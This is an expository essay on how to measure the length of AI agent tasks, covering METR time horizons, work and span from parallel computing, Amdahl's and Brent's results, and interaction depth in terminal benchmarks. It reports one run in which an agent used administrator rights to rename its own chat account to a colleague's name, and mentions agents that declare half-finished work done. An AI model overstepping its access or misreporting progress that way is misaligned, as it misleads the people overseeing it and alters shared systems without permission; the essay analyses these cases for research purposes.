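# Serial Depth and Decomposability in Long AI Agent Tasks

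## What makes an agent task long

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on files, websites or other software and using the results to choose what to do next. Researchers often describe progress in agents by the length of the tasks agents can finish. A task can be long because it has many separate pieces, or because each step needs the result of the one before.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the research nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which a thousand people could finish in an hour. It takes the same view of searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words. Its example of a task that does take many hours is debugging a complicated system, where every repair reveals further faults that "only make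 sense if you know what you already tried". Extra engineers would help a little, since they could test different guesses about the current fault in parallel, but nobody would see the fourth fault until somebody had fixed the third.

METR deals with the ambiguity in its own tests by choosing tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Work outside a test is rarely so uniform. A company that moves its website to new software may have five hundred pages to convert, which five hundred people could share, along with a stubborn fault in the payment system that can't be divided up that way. The total number of hours would not show how much of the job could be split.

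### The parts of an agent

Nearly every current agent is built around a language model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as generating or summarising text. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each call to the model produces one stretch of text, and then the model stops. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own.

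Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final output. This lets a model do a good deal of step-by-step work in a single call before it acts, so a problem can require long reasoning but only one action.

Engineers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop, passes it tool outputs and limits its turns. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest kind. The harness gives the model the task in an opening message, and the model replies with one command for Bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. The harness runs the command, adds the command and its result, including any errors, to the conversation, and calls the model again on the whole conversation. This repeats until the model submits its work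 with a special command.

A turn is one cycle in which the agent issues commands and then reads their output. How much fits into a turn depends on the harness and on the model's habits. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that accepts a batch of commands in one reply, including scripts with branches and loops. The harness shows the model at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waits at most 60 seconds for a command before calling the model again, so a five-minute installation can take several turns of waiting. Inspecting ten files takes a model ten turns if it reads them one at a time, but only one if it writes a short script for all ten. Huang and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of reporting a task's length as the number of turns some model took.

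The conversation grows with every turn, but a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Belcak and colleagues compare the windows of recent models with the lengths of books. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, a little more than three copies of *The Great Gatsby*, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol has one of 1.05 million tokens, more than enough for *War and Peace*. When a run outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten the history, for instance by replacing older turns with a summary, or the run cannot continue properly.

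*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, criticises the field for constantly conflating long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory. It defines the horizon as a property of the task (how many sequential decisions or actions it requires), context length as a property of the model, and memory as a property of the system built around the model. Each can vary without the others. A harness that summarises aggressively can let a model with a small context window complete a very long task, though the summaries may omit a detail that turns out to be important. A model with a very large window may still begin every session with no record of the last one.

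The word "agent" is less settled than the other terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent by its behaviour, as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Developers differ on whether the term includes the harness. Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model together with the method of prompting it, while Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, include the harness. The wider sense is better suited to questions about length, because the harness determines how much of the run's history the model can see and when the run has to stop.

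The best-known measure of task length uses human time rather than turns. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours (METR has timed skilled people on most of its tasks). METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, explains that the figure is the amount of "serial human labor" the AI can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and correction. Two human hours may therefore correspond to well under an hour of running time and rather few turns. Calling the labor "serial"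 also assumes that the work must be done in sequence, as in debugging. METR tries to select tasks of this kind, but human completion time alone doesn't show whether a particular two-hour task contains two hours of dependent steps.

### One run, several lengths

Wang, Wen and colleagues begin their study with a failed run from a public collection of agent runs in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then clone the repository (make a working copy of it) and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had cloned nothing, and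 its account still had the wrong name.

The agent took 98 actions, so this run was long by number of turns, but more than four-fifths of those actions were waits. The run lasted 22 minutes. The agent changed things outside itself twice, when it renamed an account and when it sent a message to the wrong person. Wang, Wen and colleagues regard those two changes as the part that matters. They also list tool calls, tokens, sessions and the number of agents as measures of a run's length.

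These measures diverge between benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as much as within a single run. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens while the individual decisions stay simple. RE-Bench, which gives agents problems in AI research, limits them to a time budget of up to eight hours. Calling both "long" is true but not very helpful. Wang, Wen and colleagues conclude that no single count of steps defines a long task. They reserve the term long-horizon for tasks whose outcome "materially depends" on whether the agent, over repeated interactions, can maintain its state, respect the links between steps or recover from errors. That description seems right, but it only sorts tasks into long and not long, with some latitude in the word "materially", and cannot be used to rank two long tasks against each other.

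### What the task requires and what the run takes

The 98 actions are a poor measure of the task's length. Someone competent would have found Alex Turner in the directory, sent a message, read the reply, cloned the repository and started the server, in roughly half a dozen turns. Most of these steps have to happen in order, since cloning the repository requires an address that arrives only in the reply. So the task required a short chain of steps, and the run was long because the agent made a mistake near the start and never checked it.

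The length a task requires is different from its realised length, which is the length of a particular run and is much easier to observe. Wang, Wen and colleagues remark that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A run can also be too short. Chen and colleagues mention agents that declare a half-finished job done, and a log of such a run would make the task look smaller than it is.

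In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's intrinsic horizon, written H\*, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy (the best possible way of choosing actions) could complete it. They argue that an agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part is failing repeatedly at a short task. In their example, an agent buys wireless headphones online for under $200 by searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and so on to the checkout. H\* for this task is 8, however many attempts a particular agent needs.

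Wang, Bai and colleagues propose finding H\*, the minimum number of actions a task requires, from expert demonstrations, from solvers that have access to the solution, or from a formal specification of the task. A demonstration gives only an upper limit on H\*, because the expert may have missed a shorter route. The required length also depends on what the solver knows at the outset. An agent that already had the repository's address would not have needed the chat. METR similarly notes that its two-hour tasks would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little background, and that a person who knew the code well might be quicker.

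There is a further difficulty, and it leads back to the thousand maths problems. Suppose that the shopper has to buy ten unrelated items, at 8 actions each. Wang, Bai and colleagues give a formula for tasks that they make by combining independent ones:

H\*(combined) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₖ + ε

Here k is the number of tasks combined, and ε ≥ 0 is the number of extra actions needed to switch between them and check that one has not disturbed another. Ten purchases take at least 80 actions, and an 80-step investigation in which every step depends on the last would also take 80. Ten agents could make the ten purchases in the time one purchase takes, but adding agents could not shorten the investigation this way. Excluding an agent's unnecessary actions therefore gives a better count of the actions in a task but does not show how those actions depend on one another. The theory of parallel computing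 supplies the two numbers needed for each task, the work (total effort) and the span (the longest chain of steps that must be done in order).

### Two questions about length

Much of the interest in long tasks comes from what happens when a run passes some limit. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists four: the context window of one model call, the lifetime of one process or session, the interval between a supervisor's checks, and the time until a component the agent relies on fails. A run's length in tokens determines whether it fills the context window, while its length in minutes determines whether it outlasts the interval between checks. If the supervisor of the simulated company had checked in once an hour, the whole episode of the renamed account could have happened between two checks.

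A task can be long because it has many separate pieces or because its steps form a chain, and it matters which kind of length limits what agents can do. Suppose an agent succeeds at one-hour tasks and fails at forty-hour ones. If the forty hours consist of separate pieces, its operator can give one piece to each of forty copies, which removes much of the difficulty. If the hours form a chain, forty copies help only to the extent that each can pass on everything the next needs to know, and an early mistake may spoil all the later steps.

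The other question is which kind of length matters for the harm that agents could do. Sending ten thousand separate fraudulent messages takes a lot of activity, but almost none of it depends on earlier steps. An intrusion into a company's network consists mostly of dependent steps, because the attacker has to learn from each machine how to reach the next, and this may give a defender more chances to notice. Harm also doesn't have to grow with any of the usual measures of length. In the run at the simulated company, the 81 turns of waiting make up most of the log but changed nothing, because the agent had already made both of its external changes. Restoring the agent's own earlier state, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out, would not have brought back the account's old name.

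## Total work and the longest chain of dependent steps

Decades before anyone built an AI agent, designers of multiprocessor computers had to work out how much of a job they could divide among the processors. They draw the job as a task graph, in which each step points to the steps that need its result. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a step would then have to wait for itself.

Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, describe a job by its work and its span. The work, T₁, is the total effort over all the steps, which is also the time one worker would need alone. The span, T∞, also called the critical path, is the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, which is the time the job would take with unlimited workers. Work divided by span gives the parallelism, the greatest speed-up that extra workers can bring. METR's thousand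 one-hour maths problems have a work of 1,000 hours, a span of one hour and a parallelism of 1,000.

### A sixty-hour job and a twenty-one-hour job

Suppose a program needs four hours of design, then forty independent modules that take an hour each, then sixteen hours of integration (making the modules work together), which has to happen in strict order. The work is 4 + 40 + 16 = 60 hours. The longest chain runs through the design, any one module and the integration, so the span is 4 + 1 + 16 = 21 hours. The parallelism is 60/21, or about 2.9. Even forty developers or forty agents would finish less than three times as fast as one developer.

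In the kind of debugging METR describes, each repair reveals the next fault, so the work and span of 21 hours of such debugging are both 21 hours.

| Workers | Hours to build the program | Hours to finish the debugging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 21 |
| 2 | 40 | 21 |
| 8 | 25 | 21 |
| 40 or more | 21 | 21 |

The program takes one person nearly three times as long as the debugging, but a team of forty needs the same amount of time for each, even though the debugging is about a third as much work.

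### How fast a given number of workers can finish

With eight workers the program takes 4 hours of design, 5 hours for the modules and 16 hours of integration. Few real jobs have such a tidy graph, and Blelloch and colleagues note that finding the fastest schedule for an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays quick as graphs grow. Limits on the finishing time are much easier to find. If Tₚ is the best possible time with p workers, then

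max(T₁/p, T∞) ≤ Tₚ ≤ (T₁ − T∞)/p + T∞

The lower limit follows from two facts in Blumofe's lecture slides (2006). In an hour, p workers can do at most p hours of work, and no number of workers can finish sooner than the longest chain takes. The upper limit comes from Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). The proof divides the job into T∞ levels of one-hour steps, where all the steps on a level can run at once. If level i has sᵢ steps, p workers finish it in sᵢ/p hours, rounded up, and rounding up adds at most (p − 1)/p of an hour. Adding up the levels gives at most T₁/p + T∞(p − 1)/p, which rearranges into the upper limit above. With eight workers, the program's limits are 21 and 25.9 hours, and the actual time is 25 hours.

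Blelloch and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit, T₁/p + T∞, for any team that follows a "greedy" rule, under which nobody sits idle while a step is ready. Such a team never takes more than twice the best possible time. The team needs to know only which steps are ready now, so the rule also works when the team discovers the job as it goes.

*Cilk*, a paper by Blumofe, Joerg and colleagues on a system for running parallel programs, found that work and critical path together accurately model how long real programs take. The theory fits people and agents less well because Brent leaves out the time that processors spend communicating. A developer who takes over a module, for example, has to read the design first.

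A cruder calculation is better known. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors. He estimated that 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping, which moved data around and seemed to be sequential. Special-purpose machines might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third, so he put the greatest gain from parallel hardware at five to seven times. His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now has Amdahl's name:

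speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of one worker's time spent on the serial parts, and N is the number of workers. The speed-up stays below 1/s for any N. In the example s is 20/60, so eight workers are 2.4 times as fast as one, which agrees with the table. The formula gives a limit of 3.0 instead of the task graph's 2.9 because it allows the forty hours of module work to be divided without limit, while each module in the task graph takes an hour.

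Gustafson thought Amdahl's formula misled people. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had three physics simulations with serial shares between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which the formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. The group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. It had enlarged the simulations to fill the machine, as users with more processors generally do, and the serial parts had hardly grown. In the same way, a company with more developers might order 400 modules instead of forty. If the design and integration still took 20 hours, the work would be 420 hours, the span 21 and the parallelism 20. In software, though, ten times as many parts will probably take longer to fit together.

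### The same formula inside agent software

Some of the software that runs agents now computes the critical path. Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, describe a runtime (the program that executes an agent's plans) that looks for steps that do not depend on each other. In their example, an agent plans to look up Apple's share price, look up a sentiment score for Microsoft and compare the two. An agent that works strictly in order takes the sum of all the step times. The runtime starts both lookups at once, and the total becomes

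L(total) = the maximum, over all paths through the graph, of the sum of L(step) along the path

where L is the time (latency) a step takes. This is the span, measured in seconds. If the lookups take 3 and 5 seconds and the comparison takes 2, the plan takes 7 seconds instead of 10. The formula assumes that the runtime has the capacity to run every independent step at once.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same formula and compares it with cost, which adds up over all steps, including those off the critical path. Making the 3-second lookup cheaper would therefore save money but no time.

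Neither work nor span accounts for mistakes. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that when a result depends on two parallel steps both succeeding, their reliabilities multiply, as they would in a chain. If each of the forty modules is right 98% of the time and failures are independent, all forty are right in only about 45% of attempts. But because the modules are separate, a developer can redo a bad one without touching the other thirty-nine.

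### What creates a dependency

An arrow in a task graph can have quite different causes, and some are much easier to remove than others.

| Cause | Example | What might remove the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A module reads a file that another module produces | Agreeing on the file's format early and testing with a made-up file |
| A decision | Developers must know which payment company the program will use | Writing for both candidates and discarding one |
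| An observation | The next fault shows only after a repair | Guessing the result and checking the guess later |
| A shared resource | Two modules need the only test server | A second server |
| A convention | Company rules require a colleague's approval before the next change | A different rule |

The arrow for a shared resource is slightly inaccurate, because an arrow in either direction imposes an order the task does not require. Two modules can use the test server in either order, just not at the same time. Sharing can still reduce performance. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a common memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver 1.8 times the performance, because their requests would sometimes collide.

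Dependencies set by convention are the easiest to remove in theory, but an approval step may be the only point at which anyone would notice a mistake. In that case, removing the dependency shortens the job by removing a safeguard.

Cao and colleagues describe a technique for observations called speculative execution. While a slow tool is running, the model predicts its output and works out the next step from the prediction. The runtime keeps that step if the real output matches and discards it otherwise. They expect this to save a good deal of time when outputs are predictable, as with routine database requests. It should help much less with debugging, where the engineer runs a test because she can't predict the result. She could prepare for every possible result, but twenty successive tests with two outcomes each have more than a million combinations. This makes chains that come from an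 unknown environment among the hardest to shorten.

### When a chain is irreducible

An irreducible chain is a chain of dependent steps that no known reorganisation of the task shortens. Many chains that look irreducible can be shortened.

Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions, and each needs the total from the one before, so this method has a span of 1,023. The order of additions doesn't affect a sum, so one can instead add the numbers in 512 pairs, then add the 512 results in 256 pairs, and so on, reaching the answer after ten levels. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the span is now ten. Brent notes that ten is the minimum, because each addition combines two values, so after nine levels no result can depend on more than 512 of the numbers.

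Brent's main theorem shows that processors can work in parallel even on nested expressions such as a + x(b + y(c + z(…))), where regrouping seems impossible because each bracket depends on the one inside it. His method treats an inner bracket as an unknown u. The whole expression then always has the form (Au + B)/(Cu + D), so while some processors calculate u, others can calculate A, B, C and D. With enough processors, an expression with 1,024 terms takes at most about 40 steps, though the method can require up to roughly ten times as many operations.

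Sometimes a different method has a shorter chain. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, give the example of sorting. If processors sort separate parts of a list and then merge them, one processor has to go through the entire list in the last merge, even if others are free. Instead, the processors can compare every item with every other item at once and count how many others each item exceeds, which gives its place in the sorted list. For a thousand items this takes about a million comparisons instead of about ten thousand, but the time grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

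No such attempt has succeeded with repeated squaring. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed using it to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a certain time had passed. They rejected the cryptographer Ralph Merkle's method for making puzzles, which uses a key short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility, because a thousand computers would find the key a thousand times faster. Their calculation starts with a number a, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a large number n, squares that remainder, and so on t times. The result unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the previous remainder, and the only parallelism they could see was a little within each squaring. To lock a message for T seconds, the sender sets t to T times the number of squarings a computer can do per second.

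The sender can get the answer without waiting, through a very short chain of steps, because she made n by multiplying two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who knows them can replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). In a toy case with n = 77 = 7 × 11, a = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the factors divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, finds a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes of realistic size, finding the factors would take a solver far longer than doing the squarings, so the solver cannot shorten the chain.

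Rivest and colleagues say only that repeated squaring seems to be intrinsically sequential, and the same caution applies to the general theory. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem feasible if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. A feasible problem is highly parallel if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of its size, using a number of processors that is at most a fixed power of the size. Otherwise, it is inherently sequential. The main candidates are the P-complete problems, the hardest feasible problems, because a highly parallel method for any of them would yield one for every feasible problem. The standard example is computing the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs.

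Nobody has proved that any P-complete problem is inherently sequential. A proof would show that P, the class of feasible problems, is larger than NC, the class of highly parallel ones, which is still an open question. The belief that P-complete problems are sequential rests on many failed attempts to parallelise them, and the lecture notes *Parallel complexity theory* call it a "general, even though unproven, consensus". Time-lock puzzles depend on a separate conjecture about one particular calculation.

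The theory is also of limited use for a single job. It describes how solution times grow as a problem gets larger, but one debugging session has only one size. A P-complete problem may still run many times faster on many processors, since the theory rules out only speed-ups that reduce the running time to roughly logarithmic. A more modest test for practical tasks is to ask whether the steps in the longest chain can be regrouped, whether another method has a shorter chain, and whether workers can prepare a later step before its input arrives or guess the input. These changes must leave the result the same, since almost any job can be shortened by delivering less.

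It is not clear that the sixteen hours of integration in the sixty-hour example pass. Suppose that they consist of 39 equal merges, each joining two pieces of the program. Joining the pieces in pairs, as with the 1,024 numbers, would take six levels and about two and a half hours. The span would fall from 21 hours to about 7.5, and the greatest speed-up would rise from 2.9 to 8. This may not be possible, because merging two pieces of a program makes a larger piece with more ways to go wrong, so the later merges would probably take longer. Adding numbers avoids this problem because a sum is no harder to add than the original numbers. Calling the integration serial was an assumption, and an estimate of the span of real work contains many such assumptions.

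### Does a task have only one graph?

A real task has no single graph, and so no single span, partly because the graph depends on how finely the steps are divided. If a planner treats the forty modules as one forty-hour step called "write the code", the span of the program is 60 hours and the parallelism is 1. If each module turns out to consist of two independent half-hour parts, the span is 20.5 hours. Blelloch and colleagues can stop dividing at the single computer instruction, though even there the span can change by a logarithmic factor depending on whether a process may start many others at once or only two. Human work has no such smallest unit. Dividing a step more finely can reveal that parts of it are independent but cannot make the true chain longer, so a coarse graph either overstates the span or gets it right.

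The graph, like the number of actions a task requires, depends on what the solver knows at the start, and the sender of a time-lock puzzle is an extreme case. The span is therefore a property of the task and the solver together.

Facts that emerge only during the work are a harder problem. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* includes feedback loops, which send one agent's output back to an earlier agent for another attempt. We can draw a loop as a graph without cycles only after we know how many times it ran. The duration of each step is also uncertain. If every module is equally likely to take half an hour or an hour and a half, the average is one hour, but at least one of forty will almost certainly take an hour and a half. The expected span is then 21.5 hours, not 21. Blelloch and colleagues warn about this effect in parallel programs, since a team must wait for its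 slowest member.

A finished run has a definite graph, with every loop written out. Blelloch and colleagues define work and span in this way for programs that create new tasks as they run. But that graph gives the length of the chain in that run, which may be longer than the task requires. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports critical paths on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, a scheduler that reorganised the agents' steps cut the average critical path from 8.92 to 4.38. On the easiest, the average fell from 4.36 to 2.82. The questions had not changed, so around half of the original chain on the hardest level came from how the agents had organised the work. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) describes a system that searches for edits to a workflow's graph that shorten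 its critical path without making the answers worse.

Because of this objection, one plan or one run cannot establish a task's exact span. It gives only an upper limit for a stated solver and a stated way of dividing the work into steps, and that limit falls whenever somebody finds a plan with a shorter span. The limit is enough to distinguish the thousand maths problems from the debugging job, whose parallelisms differ by a factor of a thousand, but not to determine whether a task with an estimated span of 21 hours is actually deeper than one with an estimated span of 15.

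## How many times the agent must read a result before it can go on

The span of a task is hard to measure because it depends on how finely a planner divides the steps and on what the solver knows at the start. Both problems are smaller for agents that work in a terminal, the text interface for typing commands to a computer. Such an agent cannot react to a result until its turn ends and the harness calls the model again, so the turn is a natural unit. Huang and colleagues use it to define interaction depth (which they call "depth") as the smallest number of turns that must happen in sequence because each needs the output of the one before. They also specify what the agent does not know.

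Each of their tasks consists of an instruction, a software environment in some starting state, a reference solution (a script that completes the task) and a verifier, which is a program that checks the final state. The agent sees only the instruction and the environment. The instruction leaves many details open, such as the contents of files, the versions of programs and the default settings. Let E be the set of starting states that differ only in such details and that the reference solution, suitably adapted, could handle. A strategy π is a rule for choosing the next batch of commands from everything the agent has read so far, and n(π, e) is the number of turns it needs from state e, or infinity if it never succeeds. The depth is

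D\* = min over π of (max over e in E of n(π, e))

D\* is the number of turns the best strategy needs in the worst state, so a lucky guess does not lower it. Suppose an agent has to change the port of a web server whose settings file could be in any of three directories. Guessing the directory would fail in two of the three states, but a script that searches all three and edits the file it finds works in every state, so D\* is 1. If the server might then stop with an unpredictable error message, the agent has to read the message before it can choose a repair, so D\* is at least 2.

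The work is

W\* = min over a in A of |a|

where A is the set of command sequences that complete the task when the agent knows the starting state and the harness has no limits on reply length or waiting time. |a| is the number of lines, with one command to a line and every line of a newly written file counted too. Since W\* assumes a known state, exploring and recovering from errors add to D\* but not to W\*.

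W\* resembles the work of a task graph, but D\* differs from the span because a dependency adds a turn only if the model has to read something before it can write the next command. For example, compiling a program, running it and compressing its output form a chain of three steps, but one script can do all three, so the depth is 1.

### Rounds of questions

The idea of counting rounds comes from adaptive complexity. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, study algorithms that can learn about a function only by asking for its values. An algorithm is r-adaptive if it asks its questions in r rounds and no question depends on answers from the same round. The adaptive complexity of a problem is the fewest rounds needed to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible result, when the number of questions per round is at most polynomial in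 the size of the problem.

Balkanski and Singer study how to choose k items out of n when each extra item brings diminishing returns, as when a campaign picks people in a social network to spread a message. The standard method picks the best single item, then the best addition, and so on for k rounds. They found a method whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n and which gets arbitrarily close to a third of the best value. They also proved that no method can use substantially fewer rounds and still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value. They count rounds of questions but not the calculations between them, because in the intended applications a question may take days to answer, while the arithmetic takes almost no time.

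The number of rounds needed also depends on how good the answer must be. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* (2020) proves that it must grow polynomially as the required quality approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the best value, which is the most that an efficient method can guarantee. Similarly, Huang and colleagues point out that a difficult step in a terminal task adds no depth if the verifier doesn't check it.

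Without the limit on questions per round, an algorithm could ask for every value at once and finish in one round. The corresponding limit for an agent is the length of a reply.

### How far a script can replace reading

Suppose a program's settings file may be in one of three formats. An agent can read the file in one turn and edit it in the next, or it can use a single turn to write a script that tests the format and contains an edit for each possibility. With ten such unknowns in a row, the script may still be short. If each edit leaves the program in the same state whatever the format was, the script needs ten three-way choices in sequence, or 30 branches.

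The number of branches grows much faster when each outcome leads to a different next question, because the branches never rejoin. Ten successive unknowns with three outcomes each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final branches. At ten tokens per final branch, the script would take about 590,000 tokens, almost all for situations that do not occur. The agent can compromise by handling a few unknowns in each turn.

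| Unknowns handled per turn | End branches in each script | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 243 | 2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 |

The depth of this task is therefore 10, 5 or 2, depending on how long a reply the harness allows. The table also depends on the model being able to list every outcome in advance. It cannot do this for an unfamiliar error message or for code it must read before repairing, and it cannot step in while its script runs. Each fault in METR's debugging example probably needs at least one turn of its own.

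Merging turns is also risky. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to carry out five operations in a set order with Pacemaker, a program that manages clusters of servers, and save the output to a log. It sent all five commands in one turn. The first stopped to wait for confirmation and took the commands after it as input, so the log recorded the operations in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna ended that part of the task without reading the output.

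### Measuring depth with a stated cap

Nobody can try every strategy or list every state in E, so Huang and colleagues estimate D\* by turn-capped evaluation. In a notice added to the instruction, they tell the agent that it has at most T turns, that one reply may contain several commands, and that the verifier will grade whatever state exists after turn T. The harness then ends the run. They use caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and their estimate, D, is the smallest cap under which a model passes.

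DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempts each task twice without a cap. If both attempts fail, the task gets no estimate. Otherwise the model tries the smaller caps in increasing order, up to twice each, until it passes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash then tries only the caps below that result, so it can lower the estimate but not raise it.

The researchers needed models that merge turns when told to, so they tested for this with artificial tasks in which one short command solves each step. Some tasks had ten independent steps. In others, each of the ten steps needed the previous answer, but the agent could read all ten descriptions at the start. A script can do either kind in two or three turns. Under a cap of 3 turns, the two chosen models passed all 12 runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went through the steps one or two turns at a time, passed none. In a control task, the researchers encrypted each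 step's instructions with the previous step's answer, so no script could contain the later steps. This chain was deep, unlike the readable one, and no model passed its six-step version under the same cap.

D can be higher or lower than D\*. It is too high if both models merge badly, or if they make mistakes in the longer scripts that a tight cap requires. Adding GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 existing tasks it ran on. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone, 40 existing tasks had estimates of five turns or more, and GLM-5.3-Flash brought 11 of them below five. A third model would presumably lower a few more.

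D is too low if a model guesses correctly. It is defined for the worst state in E, but every run starts from the single state that comes with the task. A model that assumes the usual default setting passes without looking if the assumption is right, and a model that saw a public task's solution in training might not need to look at anything. Because D can be too high or too low, Huang and colleagues call it an estimate, not a bound. It is also coarse because of the spacing of the caps. A task that fails at 20 turns and passes at 40 gets a D of 40 even if 21 turns would be enough.

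Another part of D comes from the harness. Turns that an agent spends waiting for a slow command or paging through a long output count towards depth, although they require little thought. The SETA dataset's harness shows only 1,000 characters per turn, about a tenth as much as the one in this study, so an agent would need about ten times as many turns to read the same file. The depths of two tasks are comparable only if they were measured with the same harness.

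### Turn counts in existing tasks

Most benchmarks report how long agents took, not how many turns the tasks require. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 large software tasks, such as building a C compiler, and gives their length as a median of 2,347 steps, an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt and 40 to 400 hours for a human expert. The same paper lists a median of 824 steps for Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of terminal tasks. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, its shortest successful runs had a median of 8 turns. The models and the choice of tasks differ, and the meaning of a step may too, but the two medians are so far apart, by a factor of about a hundred, that there is little reason to treat either as a property of the tasks.

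Other studies point to the model as one cause of such gaps. *AgentCompass* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview takes considerably more turns on average than other models on software-engineering benchmarks, and that Claude Opus 4.8 typically takes fewer. It calls these averages "interaction depths". *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) traces one group of extremely long runs to a Gemma model that kept retrying after failures. Some turns could clearly be combined. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that 11.7% of the pairs of successive turns in the runs it analyses contain only actions, for instance when the agent writes several files one after another.

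Even with the same model, the number of steps is a poor guide to how much reasoning a task needs. In *CalibForge*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several sets of terminal tasks. CLI-Gym, a set of repair tasks, had the longest runs, with a median of 28 steps and 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The *CalibForge* tasks took 21 steps but 5,300 tokens of reasoning.

Huang and colleagues measured the depth of 734 tasks from six datasets. AI systems generated the tasks in TMax, FACET, SETA and RST, and people wrote or reviewed those in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 401 of the 734 tasks, and the medians and shares below cover only those 401. W is the number of lines in a task's reference solution. TMax has no reference solutions, so for its tasks W is the number of lines of commands the model sent.

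| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Median W | Median turns without a cap | Median D | Share with D ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 58 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 204 | 7 | 2 | 92% |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 119 | 7 | 2 | 79% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 44 | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 / 85 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Of the 296 generated tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved, 278 (94%) can be solved within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten can be solved in one turn, without the agent reading any output. The number of turns an agent takes is several times the depth. TMax reports an average of 16.3 turns, and of the 170 solved tasks that took 6 to 10 turns without a cap, 96 have a D of 1. Generated tasks have longer solutions than human-curated ones (a median of 68 lines against 17), but they are no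 more likely to need five or more turns (6% against 10%).

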